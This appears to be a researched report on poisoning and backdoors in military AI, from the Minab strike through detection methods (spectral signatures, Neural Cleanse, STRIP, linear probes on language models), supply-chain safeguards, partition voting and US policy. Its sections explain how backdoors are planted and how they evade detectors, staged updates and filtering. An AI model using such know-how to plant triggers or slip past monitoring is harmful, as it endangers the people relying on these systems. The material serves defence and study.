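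Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. US doctrine includes an optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

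In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blame analysts who built target lists before the war. They say the analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and either missed public information about a school inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound or failed to add it to the database. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

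The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the database still listed the site as military, Maven could have recommended it without any software fault, and officers who trusted the recommendation might not have looked further. An enemy who altered the entry or deleted the note could have produced the same recommendation. The press accounts point to neglect and haste, not tampering. The entry's edit history could largely settle the matter by showing whether the entry was once correct and never updated. If it instead showed an unexplained edit shortly before the war, that would call for a very different investigation.

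The Pentagon says that people remain responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to Lyngaas (2026), *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. In October the department said that its inquiry into Minab was still under way, although officials had for several months described it as almost complete. Palantir's Louis Mosley called Maven a vital tool in the war but said that the military was responsible for how it used the results and that a human always made the final decision, according to VietNamNet's *Sức mạnh AI Maven, 'bộ não' của quân đội Mỹ tại Iran*.

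These statements assign responsibility but do not explain the cause, since an officer who approves a poisoned recommendation still makes the final decision. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of these targets in advance, but a system working at that pace would also spread a corrupted entry quickly.

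### Telling an attack from an error

Ordinary faults and attacks can produce the same wrong answer in a single case, but they usually differ in which other answers are wrong, what the files and logs contain, and what makes the error go away.

| Cause | Likely pattern of errors | Evidence in files and logs | What should remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Mistakes about things that changed after a certain date | Old entries that were once accurate | Current images or records |
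| Faulty labels | Confusion between similar classes, or errors linked to one batch of labels | Wrong labels with no common mark or phrase | Correct labels and retraining |
| Changed environment | More errors on many kinds of object in a new season, region or sensor | Data and weights identical to the approved copies | Training on examples from the new conditions |
| Backdoor | Errors only when a particular mark or phrase is present | Training examples of unknown origin, or weights that differ from the approved file | Taking the mark or phrase out of the input |
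| Planted document | A false claim that matches one document or copies of it | A source with no independent support and an unclear author | Asking again without the document |

No single row is conclusive. A model can learn an accidental trigger from honest data. If every truck in the training footage carried the same unit marking, the model might call a tank with that marking a truck, and the errors would look like a backdoor. An attacker can also imitate an innocent fault. Restoring an old database entry would look like neglect, and adding wrong labels across a whole dataset like careless work. Investigators therefore need to find out who supplied or changed the data, as well as how the model behaves.

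They also need to save the evidence early. A web page may change after a chatbot has read it, and a unit that retrains or restarts the system after a strange result may destroy the best evidence of an attack.

A military that mistakes an attack for stale data will update its records and leave the backdoor in place. If it mistakes stale data for an attack, it may retaliate against a state that did nothing. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a 2026 study for the British Foreign Office, identifies the difficulty of telling attacks from errors as a source of miscalculation and mistrust between states. It also finds that a military whose AI seems vulnerable loses credibility with allies and enemies, which gives governments a reason to describe an attack as a malfunction. Governments can also be tempted to blame a foreign enemy for a deadly mistake,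 because that is easier than admitting neglect.

RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, agreed red lines and communication channels with rivals. A channel would let a government ask about a suspicious error before reacting, but a denial would mean little without evidence. Even proof of tampering may not show who did it. An insider could have made the change for money or for a foreign service, and RAND notes that the spread of attack techniques to non-state groups adds suspects.

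## Detecting poisoned data and altered models

Good logs can show who changed a file, but not whether a supplier poisoned images before delivery. To detect that kind of tampering, defenders have to examine the training data, the finished model, or the model's outputs during use. Each of these tests requires some kind of access and misses some attacks.

### Outliers in the training data

Some tests examine the images before anyone trains on them, as AutoDetect does when it flags pictures that an autoencoder rebuilds badly. Others train a model on the suspect data and then examine its internal representation of each image, the list of numbers that a layer near the end of the network produces. A model with the white-square backdoor labels both a tank stamped with the square and a real truck "truck", but it relies on the square for the tank and on the vehicle's shape for the truck. The two lists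 of numbers can therefore differ clearly even if nobody would notice the trigger.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, checks one label at a time. The defender takes the representations of all the images labelled "truck", subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each image then gets a score:

score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)²

Here *r* is the image's representation, *m* is the average representation for the label and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

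This works only if the poisoned images largely determine *v*. If they make up a share *p* of the images with that label, and their average is a distance *d* from the clean average, the gap adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance in its direction. To outweigh the natural variation, *d* may have to be 3.3 times the clean images' largest standard deviation when *p* is 10%, and 10 times when *p* is 1%. Ordinary differences between trucks can therefore hide a few poisoned images.

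The method can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. After filtering, triggers still worked 41% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 95% of the time at 20%. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, only 500 per class. At a rate of 20%, an attacker who gives every poisoned picture the same false label puts 10,000 of them into a class with 500 clean ones, so the clean pictures become the outliers. The review used every method's default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

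Activation clustering sorts the model's representations of the examples under each label into two groups and checks whether one is unusually small or clearly separate from the other. A reviewer then looks at images from the suspicious group for signs of poisoning, such as tanks labelled as trucks. But unpoisoned data can also split into groups, for example when trucks are filmed from different angles or in snow and sand. Clean-label poison is even harder to spot because the images are labelled correctly.

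### What false alarms cost

A filter raises more false alarms for each poisoned item it catches when poisoned data is rarer. In a collection of 1,000,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned images but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag about 238 poisoned images and 49,988 clean ones. Only about one in 211 flagged images would be poisoned, and another 12 or 13 poisoned images would go undetected.

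At 30 seconds per image, one person would need more than ten working weeks to review the flagged images. Few people would stay alert through 210 harmless images for each poisoned one, and even a careful reviewer might miss a faint trigger on a correctly labelled truck. Half of the flagged images would be poisoned only if the filter wrongly flagged about one clean image in 4,200.

The developer could instead discard everything the filter flags, losing 5% of the clean images. A company that trains on web pictures can collect more, but the loss matters a great deal to a military with little footage of enemy armour, because an outlier filter tends to flag whatever is unusual, such as a new vehicle, improvised armour or the first snow of the winter. If 2,000 of the million images show a newly fielded tank and the filter flags 40% of them, discarding the flagged ones removes 800 pictures of the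 vehicle that the detector most needs to learn.

Running a second filter with the same error rates on the flagged images would reduce them to about 2,725, of which 8% would be poisoned. That assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but two outlier tests are likely to flag the same rare tanks. The second filter would miss about 12 more poisoned images.

Counting the flags by supplier may work better. If one supplier delivered 10,000 images, including all 250 poisoned ones, the filter would flag about 725 of them instead of the usual 500 or so. Chance alone would almost never produce such an excess. An honest supplier who films in unusual places could have an equally high count, but a reviewer would have one batch to investigate instead of 50,225 scattered images.

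### Searching a model for its trigger

A military that buys a finished model may have no training data to check. If it has the weights and some clean pictures of its own, it can search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for every label the model can give. For the label "truck", a program starts with a random pattern and repeatedly adjusts its pixels and its extent until stamping it on ordinary pictures makes the model answer "truck". The program minimises

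(average loss on the stamped pictures, with "truck" as the correct answer) + λ × (area of the pattern)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns.

A pattern usually has to cover much of the picture before a clean model labels every car and tank a truck, but a small square is enough if the model has a backdoor for trucks. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the pattern sizes for all labels and flags any label whose pattern is far smaller than the median. For example, if the patterns for seven labels cover 14, 84, 90, 96, 100, 104 and 110 pixels, the median is 96 and the median distance from it is 8. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 12. The smallest pattern is almost seven of these units below the median, and the method treats anything more than two units below as suspicious.

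The comparison needs enough labels to establish a normal pattern size. TNO's collection of military vehicles has only three classes. If their patterns were 60, 90 and 100 pixels, the smallest would cross the threshold, although a clean model could easily produce such a difference.

The search misses triggers that are not small patterns, such as a colour filter over the whole picture. It also misses marks that make the model mislabel tanks but not cars. Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tested Neural Cleanse and two similar tools on them. The tools detected successful attacks that used a visible patch but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

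The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, encountered many such triggers. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls them "natural trojans". A model can learn them by accident from clean data, and an enemy could exploit them in the same way as planted ones. Finding a natural trojan therefore reveals a real weakness but does not prove sabotage.

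Reviewers need to understand a recovered trigger pattern before they can judge it, but it often looks like coloured noise. One TrojAI team used an image generator to turn recovered patterns into more recognisable pictures. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from lists of eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a smiley face 82% of the time, but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

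Searching for triggers in language models is much harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token phrases, and a program cannot change a word gradually as it can a pixel. The trigger might also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

### Unusual paths through a network

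Another approach is to identify which parts of the input drive a model's answers. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a system that classifies computer network traffic as benign or malicious. Militaries use such systems to protect their networks, and several of the researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

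For any single input, many common networks behave like a simple weighted sum, because some of their nodes switch off and the rest only multiply and add. The contribution of each input feature to the answer is then its value times its weight in that sum:

contribution of feature *j* = *β*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ

The method computes these contributions for every record that the model calls benign. It groups records with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one, which should represent normal traffic. An analyst then examines the features that differ most. If one of them looks like a trigger, a program finds the paths that the suspicious group uses between that feature and the first hidden layer, and deletes their weights.

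The researchers poisoned 1% of about 1.9 million traffic records. Their trigger was the packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many steps a packet can take across a network. Its highest value in each record was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in the poisoned records and labelled the malicious ones benign. In the analysis, one group contained 3,233 records, all with a value of 66, while only three of the 38,642 records in the normal group had that value.

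| Trigger | Stage | Malicious traffic recognised without the trigger | Malicious traffic recognised with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Before repair | 91.34% | 5.19% |
| One feature | After repair | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | Before repair | 90.91% | 0% |
| Two features | After repair | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The repair removed almost all of the trigger's effect without retraining and reduced accuracy on clean traffic only slightly. Activation clustering would have required the team to retrain the model and would not have identified the feature responsible.

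The test was easy, though. No clean record had a time-to-live of 66, so an analyst who listed the values would have noticed it. The network had only about 10,500 weights. The team planted the backdoor itself and did not compare its method with others on the same data. With the two-feature trigger, about 12% of the triggered records ended up in the normal group, so more complicated triggers may be harder to isolate.

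The method also needs data that contains the trigger, which a buyer of a finished model rarely has. Even with such data, it cannot distinguish a backdoor from a shortcut the model learned by accident, so an expert has to decide which it is. A network analyst knows that time-to-live alone should not prove traffic harmless, but a single pixel in a drone image has no comparable meaning for an expert to judge. Høyheim and colleagues think they could extend the method to the networks common in image recognition, but they have not yet done so.

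### Comparing a model with other models

TrojAI's teams mostly worked on finished models, because buyers often cannot see how a vendor trained a model. The organisers gave them sets of clean and backdoored models to study, then scored their detectors on hidden sets. Many detectors used weight analysis, in which a program is trained on models known to be clean or backdoored to find which statistical properties of their weights distinguish the two. The program can then score a new model quickly, without running it on any input.

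Weight analysis needs many reference models of the same kind, so a military that buys one specialised detector would have to train dozens of similar ones, half of them with backdoors. The signal also weakens as models grow. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger search has arguably been more successful, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computing power.

Some teams detected backdoors without reference models. One of the most successful methods was to train several new models to imitate the suspect model's answers, then compare their weights with the original's. A model with a backdoor differed from its copies in ways that a clean model did not.

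### Monitoring a model in use

Run-time tests check each input as it arrives. STRIP blends the input with a number of clean pictures and records the model's answers. An ordinary picture of a tank loses its distinguishing features when blended with pictures of cars and trucks, so the answers vary. A strong trigger survives the blending, and the model keeps giving the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variation by entropy:

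entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each label. With three labels, evenly spread answers have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while an answer that is 98% "truck" has only 0.16. The system flags inputs whose average entropy is unusually low.

STRIP needs neither the training data nor the weights, but it multiplies the computation. A drone that analyses 30 frames a second and blends each with ten pictures has to run its model 300 more times a second. STRIP also misses faint triggers that the blending destroys, and triggers that work only on one kind of vehicle. Abad and colleagues tested Scale-Up, another run-time method, on CIFAR-100, and average attack success remained between 49% and 84%, depending on the poisoning rate.

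A defender who has the weights can also monitor the numbers a model computes internally. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from these numbers when a language model was reading its trigger. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 when training had placed the malicious text right after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. The researchers already knew each trigger and had examples of it, so a military could use such a probe to find further uses of a known trigger, but not to discover an unknown one.

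Monitoring overall statistics takes less work but is much less effective. If a detector labels 10,000 vehicles a day and an enemy uses a trigger to make it label 20 tanks as trucks, the share of vehicles labelled "truck" rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A busy supply road might change it more than that. This monitoring is better at detecting a failed sensor or a change of season than a backdoor used once.

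### Why published scores are too optimistic

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to evade it, the kind a military should expect. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

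The team ran more than 3,000 experiments, which showed how badly a defence's results can transfer from one dataset to another. Metasift, which selects clean data before training, kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs. On CIFAR-100, models trained with it were only about 13% accurate, even when nobody had poisoned the data. Other methods did well on images of digits and failed on ImageNet-1K. A military that picks a defence for its published score could make a good detector useless.

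TrojAI's hidden test sets made cheating harder, but its detectors still adapted to the conditions of each round. Many were sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, which suggests that different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

A more serious problem is that detectors can be less reliable against weaker backdoors. In a 2024 test round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. Evaluators then ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The sample is small, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. But an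 enemy may not need a reliable trigger. If a mark hides each tank from an object-recognition model 40% of the time, an average of eight tanks in a column of 20 will go undetected.

The programme did not test language models with more than about seven billion weights, and the models that militaries now use are far larger. Its results support using several different tests before a model enters service, but they do not justify treating a pass as a guarantee that the model has no backdoor. The theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that no such guarantee is possible for every model, even in principle.

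### What a buyer can test

The vendor's terms can decide which tests are possible. The table shows what a defender needs for each.

| Test | Access needed | Result | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image outliers (AutoDetect) | Training images and a small clean set | Suspicious images | Small patches and poison without a patch |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Training data and the internal numbers of a model trained on it | Images or groups to review | Very few poisoned images, or clean-label poison |
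| Trigger search (Neural Cleanse) | Weights and some clean images | A likely trigger and its label | Large, faint or selective triggers |
| Active paths | Weights and data containing the trigger | Suspicious input features | Any trigger missing from the data |
| Weight analysis | Weights and usually many reference models | A suspicion score for the model | Large models and weak backdoors |
| Blending inputs (STRIP) | Permission to run the model, and some clean images | Suspicious inputs during use | Triggers that do not survive blending |

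If the vendor supplies the weights but not the data, the buyer can search for triggers and analyse the weights. If the vendor supplies neither, the buyer can only test the model on images of its own and monitor it in use. STRIP still works if the model returns only labels, because the buyer can count how often each label appears. The buyer can also add marks and colours to test images by hand, but this covers only the triggers it thinks of.

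A vendor could offer to run the other tests itself and send the results. That helps against poison the vendor does not know about, but not against a backdoor planted by the vendor or someone inside the company, who could run the tests on a clean copy.

### Testing on the battlefield

All of these tests examine a model or its data, but an enemy can attack the whole machine. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the SABER programme to find out what such attacks could achieve. Researchers have mostly tested attacks in laboratories where they control the data and can see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme's page, *SABER*, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

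SABER pays companies to form a red team, which plays the enemy by attacking self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that defenders had concentrated too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the surroundings. The ground vehicles carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. A trick that fools only one sensor may therefore fail.

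According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks so that the agency can measure how much this access matters. The results could show a military how much protection it gains by keeping a model's details secret, which laboratory studies rarely measure.

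The work has started, but no results were public by early December 2026. Contract records on HigherGov show that BAE Systems won up to $3.9 million, against 51 bids, for work from February 2026 to January 2028. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for exercises with ground vehicles, followed by a similar period with drones. If the schedule began in February, the ground exercises should continue until early 2027 and the drone exercises until late that year.

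SABER may reveal more about deception in the field than about poisoning. BAE's techniques include physical attacks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware specialises in physical attacks. A red team that attacks a finished vehicle can discover that a painted panel confuses it. To learn whether a test would catch a backdoor, evaluators would have to plant one during training and see whether the defenders find it.

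## Keeping tampering out and limiting its effect

No test finds every backdoor, so defenders also try to keep tampered data and models out of their systems and to limit the harm from any that get in. Their options depend on whether they act before, during or after training.

### Checking sources before training

A developer can avoid many problems by refusing data from unknown sources, but a source that was once trustworthy can change hands. Many public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures later. An attacker can buy expired addresses and put different pictures there. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published jointly with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, calls this split-view poisoning. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and that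 $60 can be enough for COYO-700M, a large public collection.

Cryptographic hashes prevent this. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If the person who compiles the list records each picture's hash, the developer can compute it again after downloading and discard any picture whose hash does not match. This takes little work even for millions of pictures, because nobody has to look at them.

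Hashes are less useful for pages that change legitimately. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit articles just before the copy is made, leaving editors no time to undo the changes. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They recommend that collectors copy pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for review.

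For ordinary web pages, which have no curator, the agencies suggest trusting material only if many websites carry it. That works against an attacker with a few sites, but the Pravda network had more than 190, so a developer who counted sites would favour its claims. The developer would need to count independent publishers instead, which is much harder. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. A military that starts from a public pre-trained model often depends on such data anyway.

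NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a joint supply-chain guide by cyber agencies from eight countries, also recommends that developers quarantine outside data on isolated machines and scan it before moving it to internal systems. This protects the network from malware, but a correctly labelled truck picture containing a faint trigger would probably pass the scan.

### What a signature proves

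A hash can't reveal tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash. Digital signatures solve this problem because the supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone later changes even one label.

A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the key holder signed it, but the data may have been falsified before then. A supplier who relabels 50 tanks as trucks and then signs the file delivers poisoned data with a valid signature. A thief who has the supplier's key can do the same. NCSC-NZ and its partners similarly warn that these checks do not cover changes made before publication.

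A provenance record tracks the history of the data. NSA and its partners recommend that developers sign the original data, that anyone who later changes it sign the change, and that the database accept only additions. If someone crops or flips a picture and keeps the result, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. The developer checks the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, should stop the run and audit the whole database.

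Suppose drone footage passes from a Ukrainian unit to a reseller, a labelling firm and finally a developer, who later finds 50 tanks labelled as trucks. With signatures at each step, the developer can see who added the labels, which other files that person changed, and which models were trained on them. Without the signatures, every file from the reseller and the labelling firm would be suspect.

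The record mainly helps after someone has discovered the poisoning, though having to sign may deter an insider. It cannot reveal edits made before the first signature. Content credentials, which attach signed information about origin and edits to a media file, can start the record closer to when a picture is taken, but they do not establish that the picture is true.

The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. An honest supplier can still sign such a statement and deliver a backdoor it has not noticed.

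### Dividing control over training

An engineer who can add data, approve it, run the training and sign the finished model can plant a backdoor alone, and every signature will be valid. If different people control these steps, at least two of them have to cooperate to plant one.

A second team can check the first by repeating its work. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe a reproducible build, in which the developer hands over the components and build instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its hash with the original's. For a trained model, this works only if both teams remove the small random differences that graphics chips often introduce during training. This check also misses any fault that both teams share, such as poisoned data or a corrupted compiler.

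In May 2025, NSA and its partners recommended adding clean data in training so that a model "forgets" the poisoned examples, as long as there are few of them. The later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues cast doubt on this advice for backdoors, which clean data failed to dilute or even strengthened. The advice may still work against mislabelled pictures without a trigger, because correct labels on similar pictures directly contradict the wrong ones.

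### Partition voting

Partition voting limits how many models each poisoned item can affect, so the developer does not need to find the poison. For example, a developer might split a collection of vehicle pictures into 51 parts, train a separate model on each, and take the majority answer. Each picture an attacker adds lands in one part, so it can influence only one model.

For a particular picture, 37 models vote "truck" and 14 vote "car". If an attacker changes 11 of the "truck" votes to "car", the result is 26 to 25 and the answer is still "truck". If the attacker changes 12, the result is 25 to 26 and the answer becomes "car". With *a* votes for the winning label and *b* for the runner-up, the number of changed votes that the result is certain to survive is

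(*a* − *b* − 1) / 2, rounded down

which gives (37 − 14 − 1) / 2 = 11. This guarantee covers any trigger and any false label, as well as clean-label poison. It also complements filtering. A filter that catches 95% of 250 poisoned pictures leaves 12 or 13, just over the number that this vote is certain to survive.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which each poisoned picture reaches a different model and changes a "truck" vote. Twelve pictures distributed at random would reach about 11 models on average, and only about eight of those would have voted "truck". An attacker who can predict which part each picture will join could get closer to the worst case.

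The guarantee also requires the developer to assign each picture to a part based only on that picture, for instance on its hash. If the developer numbered the pictures and assigned them to parts in rotation, one extra picture near the start could move thousands of others into different parts. Under a hash rule, altering an existing picture may move it from one part to another and so affect two models. The result of the vote in the example is therefore certain to withstand 11 added pictures but only five altered ones.

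If all 51 models started from the same pre-trained model, they would not be protected against poison in it, because a single backdoor could change every vote. This is a serious limitation, since most military detectors start from a pre-trained model.

The method also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only a fifty-first of the data. TNO's military collection of 1,456 images would give each model 28 or 29, while a million images would give each about 19,600. Voting corrects some of the mistakes that individual models make, but not those they share, such as failing to recognise a rare vehicle. Weaker models also split their votes more evenly, which weakens the guarantee. With a vote of 31 to 20, the answer is guaranteed against only five changes. To guarantee an answer against 250 added pictures, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed.

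Training the 51 models takes about as much computing as training one model on the whole collection, if each model makes the same number of passes through its own part. Using them takes more, because every picture has to go through all 51. A drone that analyses 30 frames a second would need 1,530 model runs a second and room for 51 sets of weights. A server that searches recorded footage could manage this more easily.

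NSA and its partners recommend combining several models because poisoned data may affect only a minority of them. NCSC-NZ and its partners instead suggest comparing models trained on different data and investigating any that disagree, but warn that this may take too many resources for lower-risk uses. For each supplier, a developer could train a model without that supplier's pictures, then compare all the models once, before deployment. The comparison could reveal a supplier whose labels are generally bad, but it would miss a backdoor unless the test pictures contained the trigger.

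### Repairing a suspect model

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights or nodes. To remove a backdoor, an engineer can run clean pictures through the model and delete the nodes that hardly respond, which should include any that react only to the trigger. This fails if the model uses the same nodes for the trigger and for ordinary vehicles. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights by training the model further on trusted pictures, after which it may no longer respond to the trigger.

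NCSC-NZ and its partners say that pruning, compression and fine-tuning are effective against malware hidden in a model's weights, because changing the weights disrupts it, but that these methods often reduce performance. The evidence on backdoors is more mixed. The repair method used by Høyheim and colleagues required data containing the trigger, and fine-tuning left some of the backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues planted almost fully effective.

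Engineers can measure the attack success rate before and after the repair only if they know the trigger. Otherwise, they can measure only how much accuracy the model lost in the repair, and cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone.

A more reliable repair is to discard the weights and train again without the suspect files. This requires clean software, a clean starting model and a provenance record that identifies those files. A military could retrain a small vehicle detector this way, but it would rarely have the training data and computers to retrain a commercial language model, so it would usually have to switch to another one.

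### Updates and rollback

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend keeping a registry of the model versions that testers have approved and testing each new version. A military can also introduce updates in stages, starting with a few drones or running the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's output. If the two versions classify 300 of 10,000 vehicles differently, reviewers can examine those 300 and might notice that most are tanks with the same mark, which the new version misclassifies as trucks.

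If the trigger never appears during the trial, both versions give normal answers. An attacker can therefore defeat staging by withholding the trigger until the whole fleet has the update. Staging works better against careless updates and corrupted ones that cause widespread errors.

After a suspicious failure, operators can roll back to an earlier approved version. They should first save the suspect version as evidence. To restore the earlier one, they need its weights and the code, settings and compiled files that ran with them. The version just before the suspect one may not be safe either. If poisoned footage entered the training data for version 12 and someone notices the fault in version 17, returning to version 16 will not remove it. The provenance record would show that version 11 was the last one trained without that footage, but version 11 may not recognise vehicles that first appeared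 in later footage.

Attackers can also misuse rollback to reinstall a version with known faults, because the signature on an old version usually remains valid. Devices should refuse older versions unless an authorised person orders the change.

As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners say that a slow decline in performance suggests ordinary data drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests tampering. This is a weak guide for a drone detector, because the first snow can lower accuracy overnight and a backdoor may affect only a few vehicles on one day. Running an older version on the same images is more informative, because a fault that appears only in the new version probably came with the update.

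### Other sensors and human checks

Other sensors can limit the harm from an undetected backdoor. Suppose a painted mark makes a camera model miss a tank 90% of the time, and a separate thermal model misses the same tank 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it 18% of the time. The errors may be related, though, if one firm labelled the training images for both models or both started from the same pre-trained model.

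The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as their number. If either sensor can raise an alert, an enemy has to fool both to hide a tank. But if either can justify a strike, fooling one is enough to make an ambulance look like a military truck. A military could therefore raise an alert when either sensor detects a target but require both to agree before a strike.

People also need independent evidence. An officer who sees only a system's summary has little basis for rejecting it, whereas the original image, its date and the source documents can expose an error. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials stopped the boarding after looking more closely at the report. Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Finding a planted database entry might take much longer than ten minutes, but the estimate suggests that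 even a very large strike campaign leaves time for more than a quick approval.

### What official guidance asks for

The two joint guides cover much of the same material, but the data sheet has more detail on protecting datasets, and the supply-chain guide has more on models and suppliers.

| Stage | NSA and partners | NCSC-NZ and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Certification from data and model providers | Background checks and a list of every component, called an AI bill of materials |
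| Storing data | Encryption, access controls and a signed record of changes | Quarantine and testing of outside data |
| Training | Filtering before every run and several models that vote | Comparison of several models, and reproducible builds |
| Use | Monitoring of inputs and outputs, and regular risk assessments | Approved versions, repeated tests and a plan for incidents |

Both documents give advice but set no numerical standard. NSA and its partners describe filtering the training data of large models as a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. NCSC-NZ and its partners say it can be hard to verify how well new security tools work. They also write that attackers are already poisoning training data, but name no victims.

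### Section 1513

The United States has a law that should make some of this advice binding on military contractors. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Defense Secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reports. It applies to a system's weights, source code and training data, and to the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy.

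Protection must be proportionate to the risk. Contractors with the most capable systems would face the strictest rules, with protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must then amend the defence acquisition rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

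Section 1513 covers companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. In its *AI Framework for CMMC*, the consultancy Elevate expects the duties to extend to subcontractors. The section's definition does not mention subcontractors, so the new rules would have to extend the duties to them. Otherwise, a labelling firm two contracts away from the Pentagon might not be covered.

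Congress set no deadline for the framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). It required only a progress report to the defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on AI cybersecurity, including protection against altered models and supply-chain attacks, and until 31 August to report on its current practices.

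### How far the Pentagon has gone

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the Section 1513 framework or changed the acquisition rules to enforce it. It may have sent Congress the June progress report privately, since the law does not require publication. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the requirement to weigh costs and benefits with a January memo in which Hegseth wrote "speed wins". They expect that Congress will have to press the department to take tampering seriously.

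The department has also suspended part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the scheme that the framework is supposed to extend. CMMC sets security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed certification from outside assessors. On 13 July the department suspended this requirement and ordered a 60-day review, arguing that the costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). Contractors must still protect the data and assess their own compliance, and the government can still make some assessments itself.

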